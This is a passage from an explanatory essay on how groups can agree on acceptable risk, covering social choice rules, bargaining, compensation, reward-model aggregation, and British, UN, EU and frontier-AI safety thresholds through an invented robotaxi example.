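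The other theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in 1973 and 1975, concerns honesty. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, uses no element of chance, and can choose any of at least three options, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. The theorem guarantees that such an opportunity exists for some set of preferences, but it doesn't establish how often one arises or whether anyone will notice it. It also doesn't cover the median on a single scale, votes between two options, or rules that use lotteries or payments.

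### Weighted sums

A *weighted sum* takes account of how strongly each party feels:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is one party's *utility*, a number that is higher for outcomes the party likes more, and each w is that party's weight. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this rule in 1955. He assumed that each party chooses between gambles by maximising its expected utility, that the group does the same, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. He proved that the group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Roughly, this is because mixing two gambles mixes everyone's expected utilities in the same proportions, and the group's expected utility can follow the same pattern only if it is a weighted sum of theirs.

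The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Suppose, for example, that the riders' utility falls steadily with trip length, and a 40-minute trip is worth no more to them than no service. The utility of the pedestrians' association depends only on pedestrian deaths. Each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst design to 1 for its best.

| Design | Riders | Association |
|---|---|---|
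| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D (no service) | 0 | 0.4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, Design B has the highest total whenever the association's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8. A lower weight favours A and a higher one favours C. People who disagree a lot about the weights can therefore still agree on B.

That agreement depends on a judgement built into the 0-to-1 scales. With equal weights, they treat 20 minutes on each of 200 million trips as being as important as 2.5 pedestrians' lives. Someone who thinks the lives matter 10 times as much should give the association a weight of about 0.91, and would choose C. Doubling all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices between gambles, so those choices can't settle how much the lives matter relative to the time, and somebody has to compare one party's interests with another's.

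Weighted sums also reward exaggeration. Suppose the riders have a weight of 0.6. If they report honestly, B wins with 0.8 to A's 0.6. If they claim that B is worth only 0.1 to them, its score falls to 0.38 and A, which they prefer, wins.

Economists have argued about the ethical meaning of Harsanyi's theorem ever since, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts. One objection is that a utility inferred from choices between gambles describes what a person would choose, not necessarily how well off they would be. Peter Diamond raised an objection about fairness in 1967. Suppose the company must test new software in either the north or the south of the city, with the same risk in both. If the two districts have equal weights, a weighted sum gives the same score to always using the south as to tossing a coin, although most people would find the coin fairer. The theorem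 also doesn't apply to people who are cautious in the way Buchak describes, because they don't maximise expected utility.

### Bargaining

John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. Parties should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. For two parties, that product is

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where d is each party's utility if the talks fail. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, so nobody needs to compare one party's scale with another's. The product also favours even results. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but a product favours the first (2 × 2 = 4, against 3 × 1 = 3).

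The result, however, depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose the city will not license any robotaxis unless the riders and the association agree. Under the utilities in the table, both parties gain from B compared with having no service, and the product of their gains is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. C gives the riders nothing and A leaves the association worse off, so the result is B. If the operator may instead launch A unless the parties agree on something else, the riders will reject any alternative because they already have what they want, and the result is A. If the regulator will impose C without a deal, the association has no reason to accept anything else, and the result is C.

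Nash's rule therefore describes well how parties with given bargaining positions might settle, but it is a poor argument that those positions are fair. The parties will also want to dispute the fallback before bargaining starts. If the city joins the talks and treats its target of 0 as a prohibition on killing, it will consider any running fleet worse than no service, so no deal can benefit everyone and the human drivers will keep driving.

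### Vetoes

A veto that covers everything has the same effect as the strictest ceiling. A narrower veto can do much less damage. If the association could block only designs that kill more pedestrians than human drivers do, it could stop Design A but not B or C.

Vetoes can also apply after launch, as a power to switch the system off. In their research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that some systems should stop only if all the overseers agree, and others if any one overseer asks. They compare the second arrangement to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate whom one member strongly opposes. They also warn that overseers might shut down a shared system so often that it becomes useless, and that a malicious person could threaten to shut down a system that society has come to depend on.

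To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose five overseers judge independently. Each has a 2% chance in any month of wrongly wanting to stop a safe system, and an 80% chance of recognising a real fault.

| Overseers needed to stop the system | Chance of a needless stop in a month | Chance of stopping for a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9.6% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 94% |
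| All five | Almost none | 33% |

The case for a majority rule here depends on the overseers making independent mistakes. If all five rely on the operator's data, they may all miss the same fault. A 6% chance of missing a fault may also be far too high for a system whose failure would be catastrophic, and the overseers might reasonably accept the needless stops.

### Compensation

Paying the people who bear more risk can sometimes get both sides to agree. Design A kills 2 more pedestrians a year than design B but saves each rider 4 minutes a trip, worth about $1.33 at the earlier figure of $20 an hour. At the American value of $14.2 million per death, the two extra deaths would cost $28.4 million a year, or about 14 cents a trip. If a million pedestrians shared that risk equally, each would face an extra 1-in-500,000 chance of death a year and receive $28.40. Riders could pay this and still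 gain about $1.19 a trip.

This rule requires the winners to compensate the losers, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that they be able to. That answers part of the complaint that riders gain by making pedestrians worse off. But $28.40 is fair only if pedestrians would accept it, and many would probably demand more. No operator can get a million people to agree, so somebody would have to accept on their behalf. And no payment could compensate the pedestrians who die.

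Payments can also discourage exaggeration. Critch and Krueger point to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which honest bidders never regret their bids. For the fleet, each party would state in money how much it preferred one design to another. The design with the highest total would win, and any party whose claim changed the result would pay for the loss it caused the others. Suppose the riders value A at $267 million more than B, while everyone else together values B at $300 million more than A. If the riders claim $400 million, they will get A but pay $300 million for something worth $267 million to them.

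This works only if the payment doesn't go to the pedestrians, because otherwise the association could increase it by inflating its own claim. Keeping everyone honest therefore conflicts with compensating the people at risk. The scheme also gives more influence to parties with more money.

### When beliefs differ too

The rules so far have assumed that everyone accepts the company's forecasts. Parties often disagree about facts as well as values, and then even a unanimous vote can be misleading. Suppose the operator and the association are voting on a one-year trial of Design A. The operator is 90% sure that the trial will succeed and lead to a permanent licence. The association is 90% sure that it will fail and lead to a permanent ban. Each assigns +10 to the result it wants, −20 to the opposite result and 0 to no trial. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both vote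 yes.

The operator should vote yes only if the probability of success is above two-thirds, and the association only if it is below one-third, so no single probability justifies both votes. A planner who weighted the two parties equally would reject the trial whatever the probability, because one party will end up with +10 and the other with −20, a total of −10.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argued that a shared preference does not bind a policymaker if people hold it for different reasons. He called such agreement *spurious unanimity*. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of a constitutional amendment may all vote for a two-thirds rule if each camp believes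 it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

People often make deals because they disagree about the future, as buyers and sellers of shares do. It is reasonable to object that stopping such deals is paternalistic when the people making them bear the losses. But in the trial of Design A, pedestrians who never voted would bear some of the losses.

Spurious unanimity also defeats Harsanyi's approach. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes theorems by Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and by Mongin (1995, 1998). Suppose each party maximises expected utility using its own probabilities, and the group does so using a single set. If the parties' beliefs differ, the group can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one party's preferences and ignoring the others'. Even a planner who accepted the operator's 90% would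 have to give the operator at least 71% of the weight before the trial looked worthwhile, and respecting unanimity in every possible choice would raise that weight to 100%.

Vaguer beliefs help only a little. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if each party considers a range of probabilities possible, the planner can give everyone some weight only if the ranges overlap. Nakamura let parties find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, and proved that the planner can then give everyone weight only if they all agree on which is *most* plausible. In principle, even a tiny difference between two forecasts is enough to cause the impossibility.

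These results are less discouraging if Mongin's argument is right, because a planner then has no duty to respect spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should bind only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. The group can then average the parties' beliefs and separately add up their utilities. In practice, the parties could first agree on someone to make a single forecast for each design and then argue about values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough, because two politicians with the same range can still agree for conflicting reasons. It proposes requiring respect for unanimity only when people also have the same tastes.

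Agreement among forecasters needs similar care. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers experts who put the same value on an option but base it on different beliefs, which gives a decision-maker reason to doubt the figure. For example, two auditors might both predict that Design B will kill 3 people a year, but if one expects the deaths to come from motorway crashes and the other from hitting pedestrians at night, at least one of them has misunderstood the car.

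### Letting the weights move

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, took a different approach. He asked what a machine should do if its owners have different beliefs and want a policy that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner, by that owner's own beliefs, without being worse for another. He found that the machine must judge each owner's prospects using that owner's beliefs. It must also change the owners' weights over time, multiplying each weight by the probability that the owner had given to what the machine has since observed:

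new weight ∝ old weight × probability the owner gave to the observations

An owner whose predictions come true therefore gains influence. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot with fixed weights can't produce it, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the colour, except when options tie, and even then it couldn't give both of them an expected 27. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their weights would never change, and the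 result would be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Suppose the fleet's operator and the association start with equal weights. The operator predicts that Design B will kill 3 people a year and the association predicts 6. If 3 people die in the first year, the operator's share of the weight rises to 72%. If 6 die, the association's share rises to 76%. This lets the parties settle their disagreement over the forecast without first agreeing on who is right.

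But deaths are rare enough for luck to matter. Even if the association is right that B kills 6 people in an average year, there is a 29% chance that 4 or fewer die in a given year, and the operator would then gain influence. The association also loses influence when its forecast is wrong, even though pedestrians have as much at stake as before.

Mongin's objection also applies here. Alice and Bob like the bet only because they disagree about the colour. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15 from the bet. The policy is efficient only according to the owners' conflicting beliefs, which seems acceptable for cake but much less so when the policy determines how well a car protects pedestrians.

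Critch and Russell assume that the owners know one another's beliefs and still disagree. They also note that the loser of a bet must remain willing to honour the contract afterwards. They want such contracts because rival countries or companies may prefer sharing one powerful AI system to racing to build their own, if the shared system's policy looks good enough to each of them.

### Sharing control to limit risk-taking

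Critch and Krueger argue that shared governance can itself make a system safer. Each group may be willing to endanger the public for its own agenda. The danger affects both groups, but each agenda matters mainly to one, so a joint body should give more weight to safety. Suppose a risky launch has a benefit of 10 for one company and none for another, and the danger does 8 units of harm to each. The first company would launch if it decided alone, since 10 − 8 = 2. A committee that counted both companies' interests would refuse, since 10 − 16 = −6. Its members may also notice dangers that one institution would have missed.

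The argument works only if the members have different agendas and the people in danger are represented on the committee. If the launch were worth 10 to both companies, the committee would approve it, since 20 − 16 = 4, even if the launch put outsiders in far greater danger. A committee of the operator and the riders would probably choose Design A.

Critch and Krueger themselves list drawbacks. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together, and their operations can interfere with each other in unexpected ways. Partners may collude against competitors or the public, and members may slip into groupthink. Larger groups are also harder to coordinate, and each member may leave a well-known danger for someone else to deal with. The argument remains untested for AI. Critch and Krueger recommend studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control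 and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, as well as disasters such as Chernobyl.

### Social choice in AI training

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly applied these ideas to language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a *reward model* that scores answers to match those choices, and then train the language model to score highly. Halpern and colleagues, who survey this work, report that the method works in practice on tasks where people mostly agree. When people disagree, the method also combines their preferences, and under ideal conditions it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would.

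It is therefore vulnerable to copies, as the Borda count is. Adding many rewordings of one answer can change the scores of the others, just as adding Design A2 helped Design A. Procaccia and colleagues proved that giving less weight to answers that resemble many others would prevent this, though developers would still have to decide which answers count as similar.

Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can score one answer above another even if every person prefers the other. This can happen because the model has to fit all the comparisons with one limited set of parameters, and getting a unanimous comparison wrong may let it fit the rest better. Their proof covers simple reward models, and later work extended it to more complex ones. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in real training.

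Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If half the people choose each of two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be split into two camps that each find the other's choice intolerable. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, so no training method can use such data to favour the answer that everyone finds tolerable. Two comparisons per person would be enough in theory, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

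*Nash learning from human feedback* does not use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy. In a cycle like the one among Designs E, F and G, it chooses each option a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues compared the methods by how far average welfare could fall short of the best possible in the worst case. When people's choices closely follow their real preferences, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad as for the Nash method, which does as well as any method can with one comparison per person. Researchers have built several training methods on this idea. A chatbot can easily vary its answers, but residents might object if a city chose its safety standard at random.

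Most of these results are theorems about simplified cases. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes no experiment in which people with conflicting limits on harm used one of these rules to settle on a single limit.

Other proposals avoid choosing a single answer. A developer can train several reward models for different groups and then show users a range of answers, write a consensus statement, or let each user choose a model. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce what users already believe. These methods are better suited to questions where people can accept different answers, such as how bluntly a chatbot should criticise an essay, than to questions that need a single answer, such as how fast a robotaxi should pass a school.

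## Who has the authority to set the target

The median of the five ceilings permits Design B, but somebody had to choose the median and decide which parties to include. The parties could vote on both questions, but they would then need a rule for counting the votes and a list of who could vote, so at some point a person or body has to decide without a formula.

Someone also has to answer for the result. If Design B kills 3 people in its first year, as forecast, their families can question a minister, sue a company or vote against a mayor. If a median of people's risk tolerances set the target, the families would have nobody to hold responsible. Someone also needs the power to reopen the decision if better sensors later make Design C as quick as B.

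### Grounds for authority

Pedestrians bear much of the risk, so their consent matters, but no operator can ask a million of them individually. Elections, representative organisations and randomly chosen panels are substitutes for individual consent, and each leaves somebody out. City elections, for example, exclude commuters who walk through the city every day but live outside it.

Expertise is another ground for authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that a body has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. A vehicle inspector passes this test when checking brakes, because everyone wants brakes that work. The argument is less useful for deciding how many minutes of travel should count as much as a death, because riders and pedestrians have different reasons.

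It also matters whether the decision-makers gain from a particular answer, and whether they can correct a bad one.

| Body | Consent of people at risk | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Ability to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Indirect, through elections | Low | Lobbying, hopes of investment | Slow |
| Regulator | Indirect, through ministers | High, but relies on company data | Blame for deaths it permitted | Fairly quick |
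| Courts | Only from those who bring a case | Good on one crash, weak on a fleet | Low | Case by case, after the harm |
| Developer | None from bystanders | Highest on its own system | Profits from early release | Quickest |
| Users | Their own only | Low | Gain time, pass on risk | Immediate, for their own rides |
| Citizens' panel | Resembles the public, but nobody elected it | Low until briefed | Low | None unless it meets again |

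Regulators have a conflict of interest that is easy to overlook. An official who approves Design B may face an inquiry into its 3 deaths, but will probably never hear from the families of the 10 people human drivers kill if it is refused. That gives the official a reason to refuse, even though refusal means 7 more deaths a year. Ministers who want investment may push for approval, but the two pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

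Since no body does well in every column, a country can divide the decision among several of them. Britain is doing this in public.

### How Britain divided the decision

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, to prepare for self-driving vehicles. They held 350 meetings and received 404 written responses. They put forward three possible standards, under which a vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

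The commissions left the choice to ministers. They concluded that acceptable safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, which is essentially a political question, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024). This was reasonable, because lawyers can't work out how many deaths are tolerable from the law on dangerous driving.

Ministers proposed the "competent and careful" standard in August 2022 and asked for views. Of the 66 replies that officials could classify, 56% supported the proposal, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. Among organisations that represented several stakeholders, support was 73%. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Some had read it as weaker than the government intended, and others wanted a stricter one, such as eliminating all deaths and serious injuries. The government kept the standard, arguing that a higher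 one could delay the technology and forgo near-term safety improvements, while the public would not accept a lower one. It therefore judged the replies by their reasoning rather than by how many took each side. That was sensible with so few replies, but it leaves the minister fully responsible for the choice.

Parliament then passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, under which a vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard". The Act gives no number. Its second section, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle meets that standard. The principles must aim at two outcomes:

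- Authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain is better because of these vehicles than it would otherwise be.

The minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, though the Act lets the minister choose which ones. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect. Elected representatives chose the two outcomes, and the minister fills in the detail.

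A design can achieve one of these outcomes without the other. Design A, for instance, would make the roads safer overall, but it would fall short of the careful-driver standard if careful and competent drivers would kill only 5 people a year on the same miles. Design B's 3 deaths would meet that standard, but if all its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, the fleet would add 3 road deaths.

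### What the 2025 call for evidence found

The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, 9 insurers, 7 trade bodies, 7 vehicle or technology developers, 4 vehicle operators and 4 local governments. No organisation responded as a disability group, academic body or local representative group.

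In their summary, officials attributed few views to particular kinds of respondent, but they did attribute several to industry. A number of industry respondents called comparisons with human drivers unhelpful and unnecessary, because forthcoming United Nations rules would already require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Some wanted any published data to be aggregated and anonymous. Several respondents asked Britain not to add requirements to the UN's.

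Safety groups wanted more from the standard. In its own response, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) argued that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling", since automated vehicles can perceive more and never stop paying attention. It also wanted to count people giving up walking or cycling because they fear the vehicles, a harm that crash statistics miss.

RoSPA wanted operators to report all near misses, as early warnings of crashes. Several companies disagreed, saying near misses were neither useful nor practical for judging a vehicle, and another respondent noted that such data isn't usually available for human drivers. The lack of human data is a good reason not to use near misses to compare cars with people, but operators could still collect them to monitor their own fleets. A fleet whose near misses double after a software update has a problem,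 however often human drivers have them.

The summary reports the arguments about how safe the vehicles should be without saying who made them. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" implied accepting the present number of deaths, and suggested alternatives such as Vision Zero or making the vehicles ten times safer than human drivers. Others expected a higher standard to raise costs, keep smaller companies out and delay the benefits. Respondents agreed more about distribution. Of the 59 who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, while a few objected that fairness had nothing to do with road safety or that the UN rules already covered it.

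The absence of these groups matters even though the exercise was not a vote. Other respondents asked whether the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users and people with guide dogs, so the concern reached officials. But a disability organisation could have described how its members actually cross roads, and officials couldn't consider that evidence because nobody submitted it.

### The draft principles of June 2026

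The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in June 2026. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
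8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory in which they operate.

Most of these describe behaviour, because respondents and participants in the department's workshops had described good driving that way. Driving examiners and vehicle certifiers have adapted the framework for testing human drivers to automated ones, and will use it first for commercial pilot schemes. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer.

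That inference is plausible but incomplete. A human driving test works partly because examiners have a century of experience with how people drive after passing it. A car could pass every test and still contain a fault that appears once in 50 million miles, and every car running the same software would share it. The department's answer is to monitor the vehicles, with the minister required to report on their performance every year. This should reveal such a fault, but only after it has caused harm.

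The department gave several reasons for not requiring more than careful and competent driving. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviours respondents listed for it were also on their lists for careful and competent driving. The UN draft also uses the phrase "careful and competent", so a stricter British rule would add work for developers and delay the safety benefits.

The lack of a definition is a poor reason, because the department also found that no clear definition of careful and competent driving had emerged. The argument about delay is stronger. In the invented fleet, launching Design B immediately saves 7 lives a year compared with human drivers. Design C would save 2 more each year, so if the city waited a year for C, it would take three and a half years to make up for the 7 lives lost. But the city might be able to launch B now and require C later. The main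 danger of a modest standard is that the operator stops improving once it has met the standard, and a government can reduce that danger by announcing in advance that the standard will rise. The department has said it could revise the standard as the technology advances, but has not committed to doing so.

Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching the safest drivers. The department replied that early pilots would be too small to show whether a vehicle met such a target. This is true of deaths, because at the British rate of 0.46 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 650 million miles without killing anyone before its record alone gave 95% confidence that it was safer. The department added that risks vary between types of road, that some police forces had recorded collisions unreliably,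 and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to demand statistical proof before launch, but weaker reasons for having no numerical target, since a minister could set one and check it once the vehicles had driven enough miles. Officials will have to compare the vehicles with careful and competent drivers in the annual report anyway, and it is hard to see how they can do that without estimating how often such drivers crash.

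### What the wording leaves undecided

The choice of robotaxi depends on that estimate. If careful and competent drivers would kill 7 people a year on the fleet's miles, Design A meets the standard. If they would kill 4, the operator must use B or C, and if they would kill 2, only C qualifies. The draft's tenth principle narrows the range a little by requiring any comparison to use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances, but it doesn't specify how good those drivers are. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more demanding definition for automated lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

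The phrase "a competent and careful driver" also appears in British criminal law, in the definitions of careless and dangerous driving. Cyclists have objected to it for this reason, and Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* calls its use in those definitions "hugely problematic". Some respondents to the call for evidence added that court decisions contain no absolute standard of careless driving, so they can't supply one for careful driving either. Courts are used to judging whether a driver should have braked sooner, and have had no reason to calculate how many people a million careful drivers would kill.

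The principles also leave open how risk should be distributed. Under the sixth, vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. Compared with human drivers, Design A raises pedestrian deaths by half and cuts total deaths by 40%. One official could call the increase in pedestrian deaths disproportionate, while another could disagree because the fall in total deaths is larger. In explaining the draft, the department set a stricter standard than the principle does, writing that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out Design A.

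In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, writing for a law firm, raise similar concerns about the draft's wording. Under the draft, vehicles should "seek to" minimise risk, but the firm would rather they had to take active steps to do so. The firm also thought "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounded weaker than the standard of a careful driver.

The regulator and the pedestrians' association might both accept vague wording like "careful and competent" when they could never agree on 4 deaths or 2, and its meaning can become stricter as cars improve. But authorising a vehicle still requires someone to settle on a number, through an official's judgement or a developer's safety case, and fewer people will see that choice than saw the consultation.

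### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The published responses broadly continue the earlier dispute. CIHT (2026), a body for transport professionals, argued in late August that the vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries, not just match careful drivers. It also wanted safety judged across the whole road network, since the vehicles might increase traffic and draw people away from buses.

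Even supporters of the draft want it to be clearer, though they disagree about how. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport-technology association ITS UK, calls the draft a sensible foundation that needs clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade body techUK, says that the standard is right and that behaviour-based principles are better than numerical targets. It asks for more guidance but also for flexibility, with officials judging behaviour proportionately and in context. Objective metrics would limit that flexibility, so the department may struggle to satisfy both groups.

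The department must now analyse the responses before putting a final statement to Parliament. A separate consultation on matters such as insurers' access to data was still pending when Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) was updated on 24 September, and techUK expects it around the turn of the year. The department expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

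London's elected assembly has disputed who should decide. The UK government is responsible for the safety standard, as the ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* confirms. It also allows companies to test vehicles in London without the agreement of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. It grants permits for driverless passenger services too, but needs TfL's consent, whereas TfL licenses ordinary taxis itself. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called for the government to transfer the power over permits to TfL.

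The committee's doubts were partly about evidence. In its June consultation, the department had cited a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. The department acknowledged that the findings came from one company and might not apply elsewhere. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned operators' safety claims. The committee was not convinced that American results would apply in London.

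In response, techUK argued that the committee had emphasised risks and given too little weight to national safeguards, and that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. Each side has a point. Londoners will share the roads with the cars, and their representatives know the streets. But a developer that had to meet a different standard in every city might launch in none of them, and a city that refused a fleet safer than human drivers would leave its residents at greater risk. London can currently veto a service but has little power to shape its permit, so it may refuse services it would have accepted with conditions.

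### American and UN approaches

The draft UN regulation also requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, show that it manages safety well throughout the company, and report on its vehicles in service. Authorities check all this before the vehicle goes on sale. As of June 2026, the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

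The United States has traditionally relied more on manufacturers and on correcting problems later. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The federal regulator can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to expand paid services in San Francisco despite objections from city officials. In October, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

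The American approach gets cars onto the road sooner and collects evidence from real traffic, but the public may first learn from a crash what risk a company was willing to take. British ministers must at least describe the acceptable standard before they authorise anything.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act comes closest to an outside check. It requires these developers to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

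A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write down how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. Normally it defines measurable tiers, based at least on what the model can do, and explains why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin for uncertainty, and it may continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code doesn't set a maximum probability or number of deaths. European officials can therefore insist that a company have and justify a tolerance, but the company proposes the level.

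Companies' own frameworks mostly specify capabilities and safeguards. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of such harm before releasing a model with a "High" capability in an area such as biology. Google DeepMind similarly uses "critical capability levels" that call for stronger protection.

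"Sufficiently" is even vaguer than "careful and competent". Suppose an attack would kill 5,000 people. A 1-in-1,000 chance of it each year means 5 expected deaths a year, and a 1-in-100,000 chance means 0.05. A developer could describe either risk as sufficiently small, although one is a hundred times the other. Companies can fairly answer that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to write them down, and that a capability test at least gives a result people can check.

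Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether the company pauses could therefore depend on how close its rivals are, even if the model is equally dangerous in either case.

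Invented numbers can illustrate a serious argument for such a condition. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, 9% if everyone continues, and 2% if everyone stops. The careful company then makes the world slightly safer by continuing. But every company may believe it is the careful one. If they all continue for that reason, the risk stays at 9%, and no company can lower it to 2% by stopping alone.

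### Developers or public bodies

Developers are better placed than governments to know what their models can do. They see dangerous capabilities first and can change a threshold in weeks, while a legislature might take years to write a limit and then find that it measures the wrong thing. But this expertise helps them estimate how large a risk is, not decide how much of it other people should have to bear. The British Act separates these tasks by having companies supply the evidence and a minister make the decision. A government could do the same with AI models if it had its own experts and enough access to test the companies' claims.

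Voluntary thresholds are better than none while the law is still developing, and a company that publishes one gives outsiders a standard to hold it to. However, the company can withdraw it. Anthropic ended its pause pledge by revising its own policy, without needing outside approval. A developer also profits from an early release, while people who never use its products share the danger.

A public authority could represent those people and, unlike any single company, could require every developer under its jurisdiction to stop at the same time. But a catastrophe could cross borders, and a government may worry about rival countries just as companies worry about competitors. International rules would help, and the UN's work on vehicles shows that countries can negotiate a common standard. Vehicles are an easier case, though, because officials have crash records and everyone has some idea of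 what a careful and competent driver does, while there is no familiar equivalent for a model that can do advanced biology.

A government could begin to control risk tolerance before setting a numerical limit. It could require someone independent of the developer to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and require the developer to get approval before weakening a published commitment. Critics of public control can reasonably ask how a government could set a tolerance it cannot yet measure, but it could impose both requirements while the right level is still in dispute.

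## Turning an agreed target into an objective

Suppose the five parties accept the median of their ceilings and agree that the robotaxi fleet may cause "at most 4 deaths a year". Engineers need a formula to train the cars, and several formulas fit those words but lead to different designs. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neither the ISO 26262 standard, which covers the safety of vehicle electronics, nor the SOTIF standard, which covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, defines safety in a way that engineers could put into an objective function. ISO 26262 gives each hazard an integrity level, but *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard omits both the risk criteria behind those levels and the amount by which risk must fall.

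### A price on each death

The most direct formula subtracts a penalty for deaths from the value of everything else the system does:

score = value of the service − w × expected deaths

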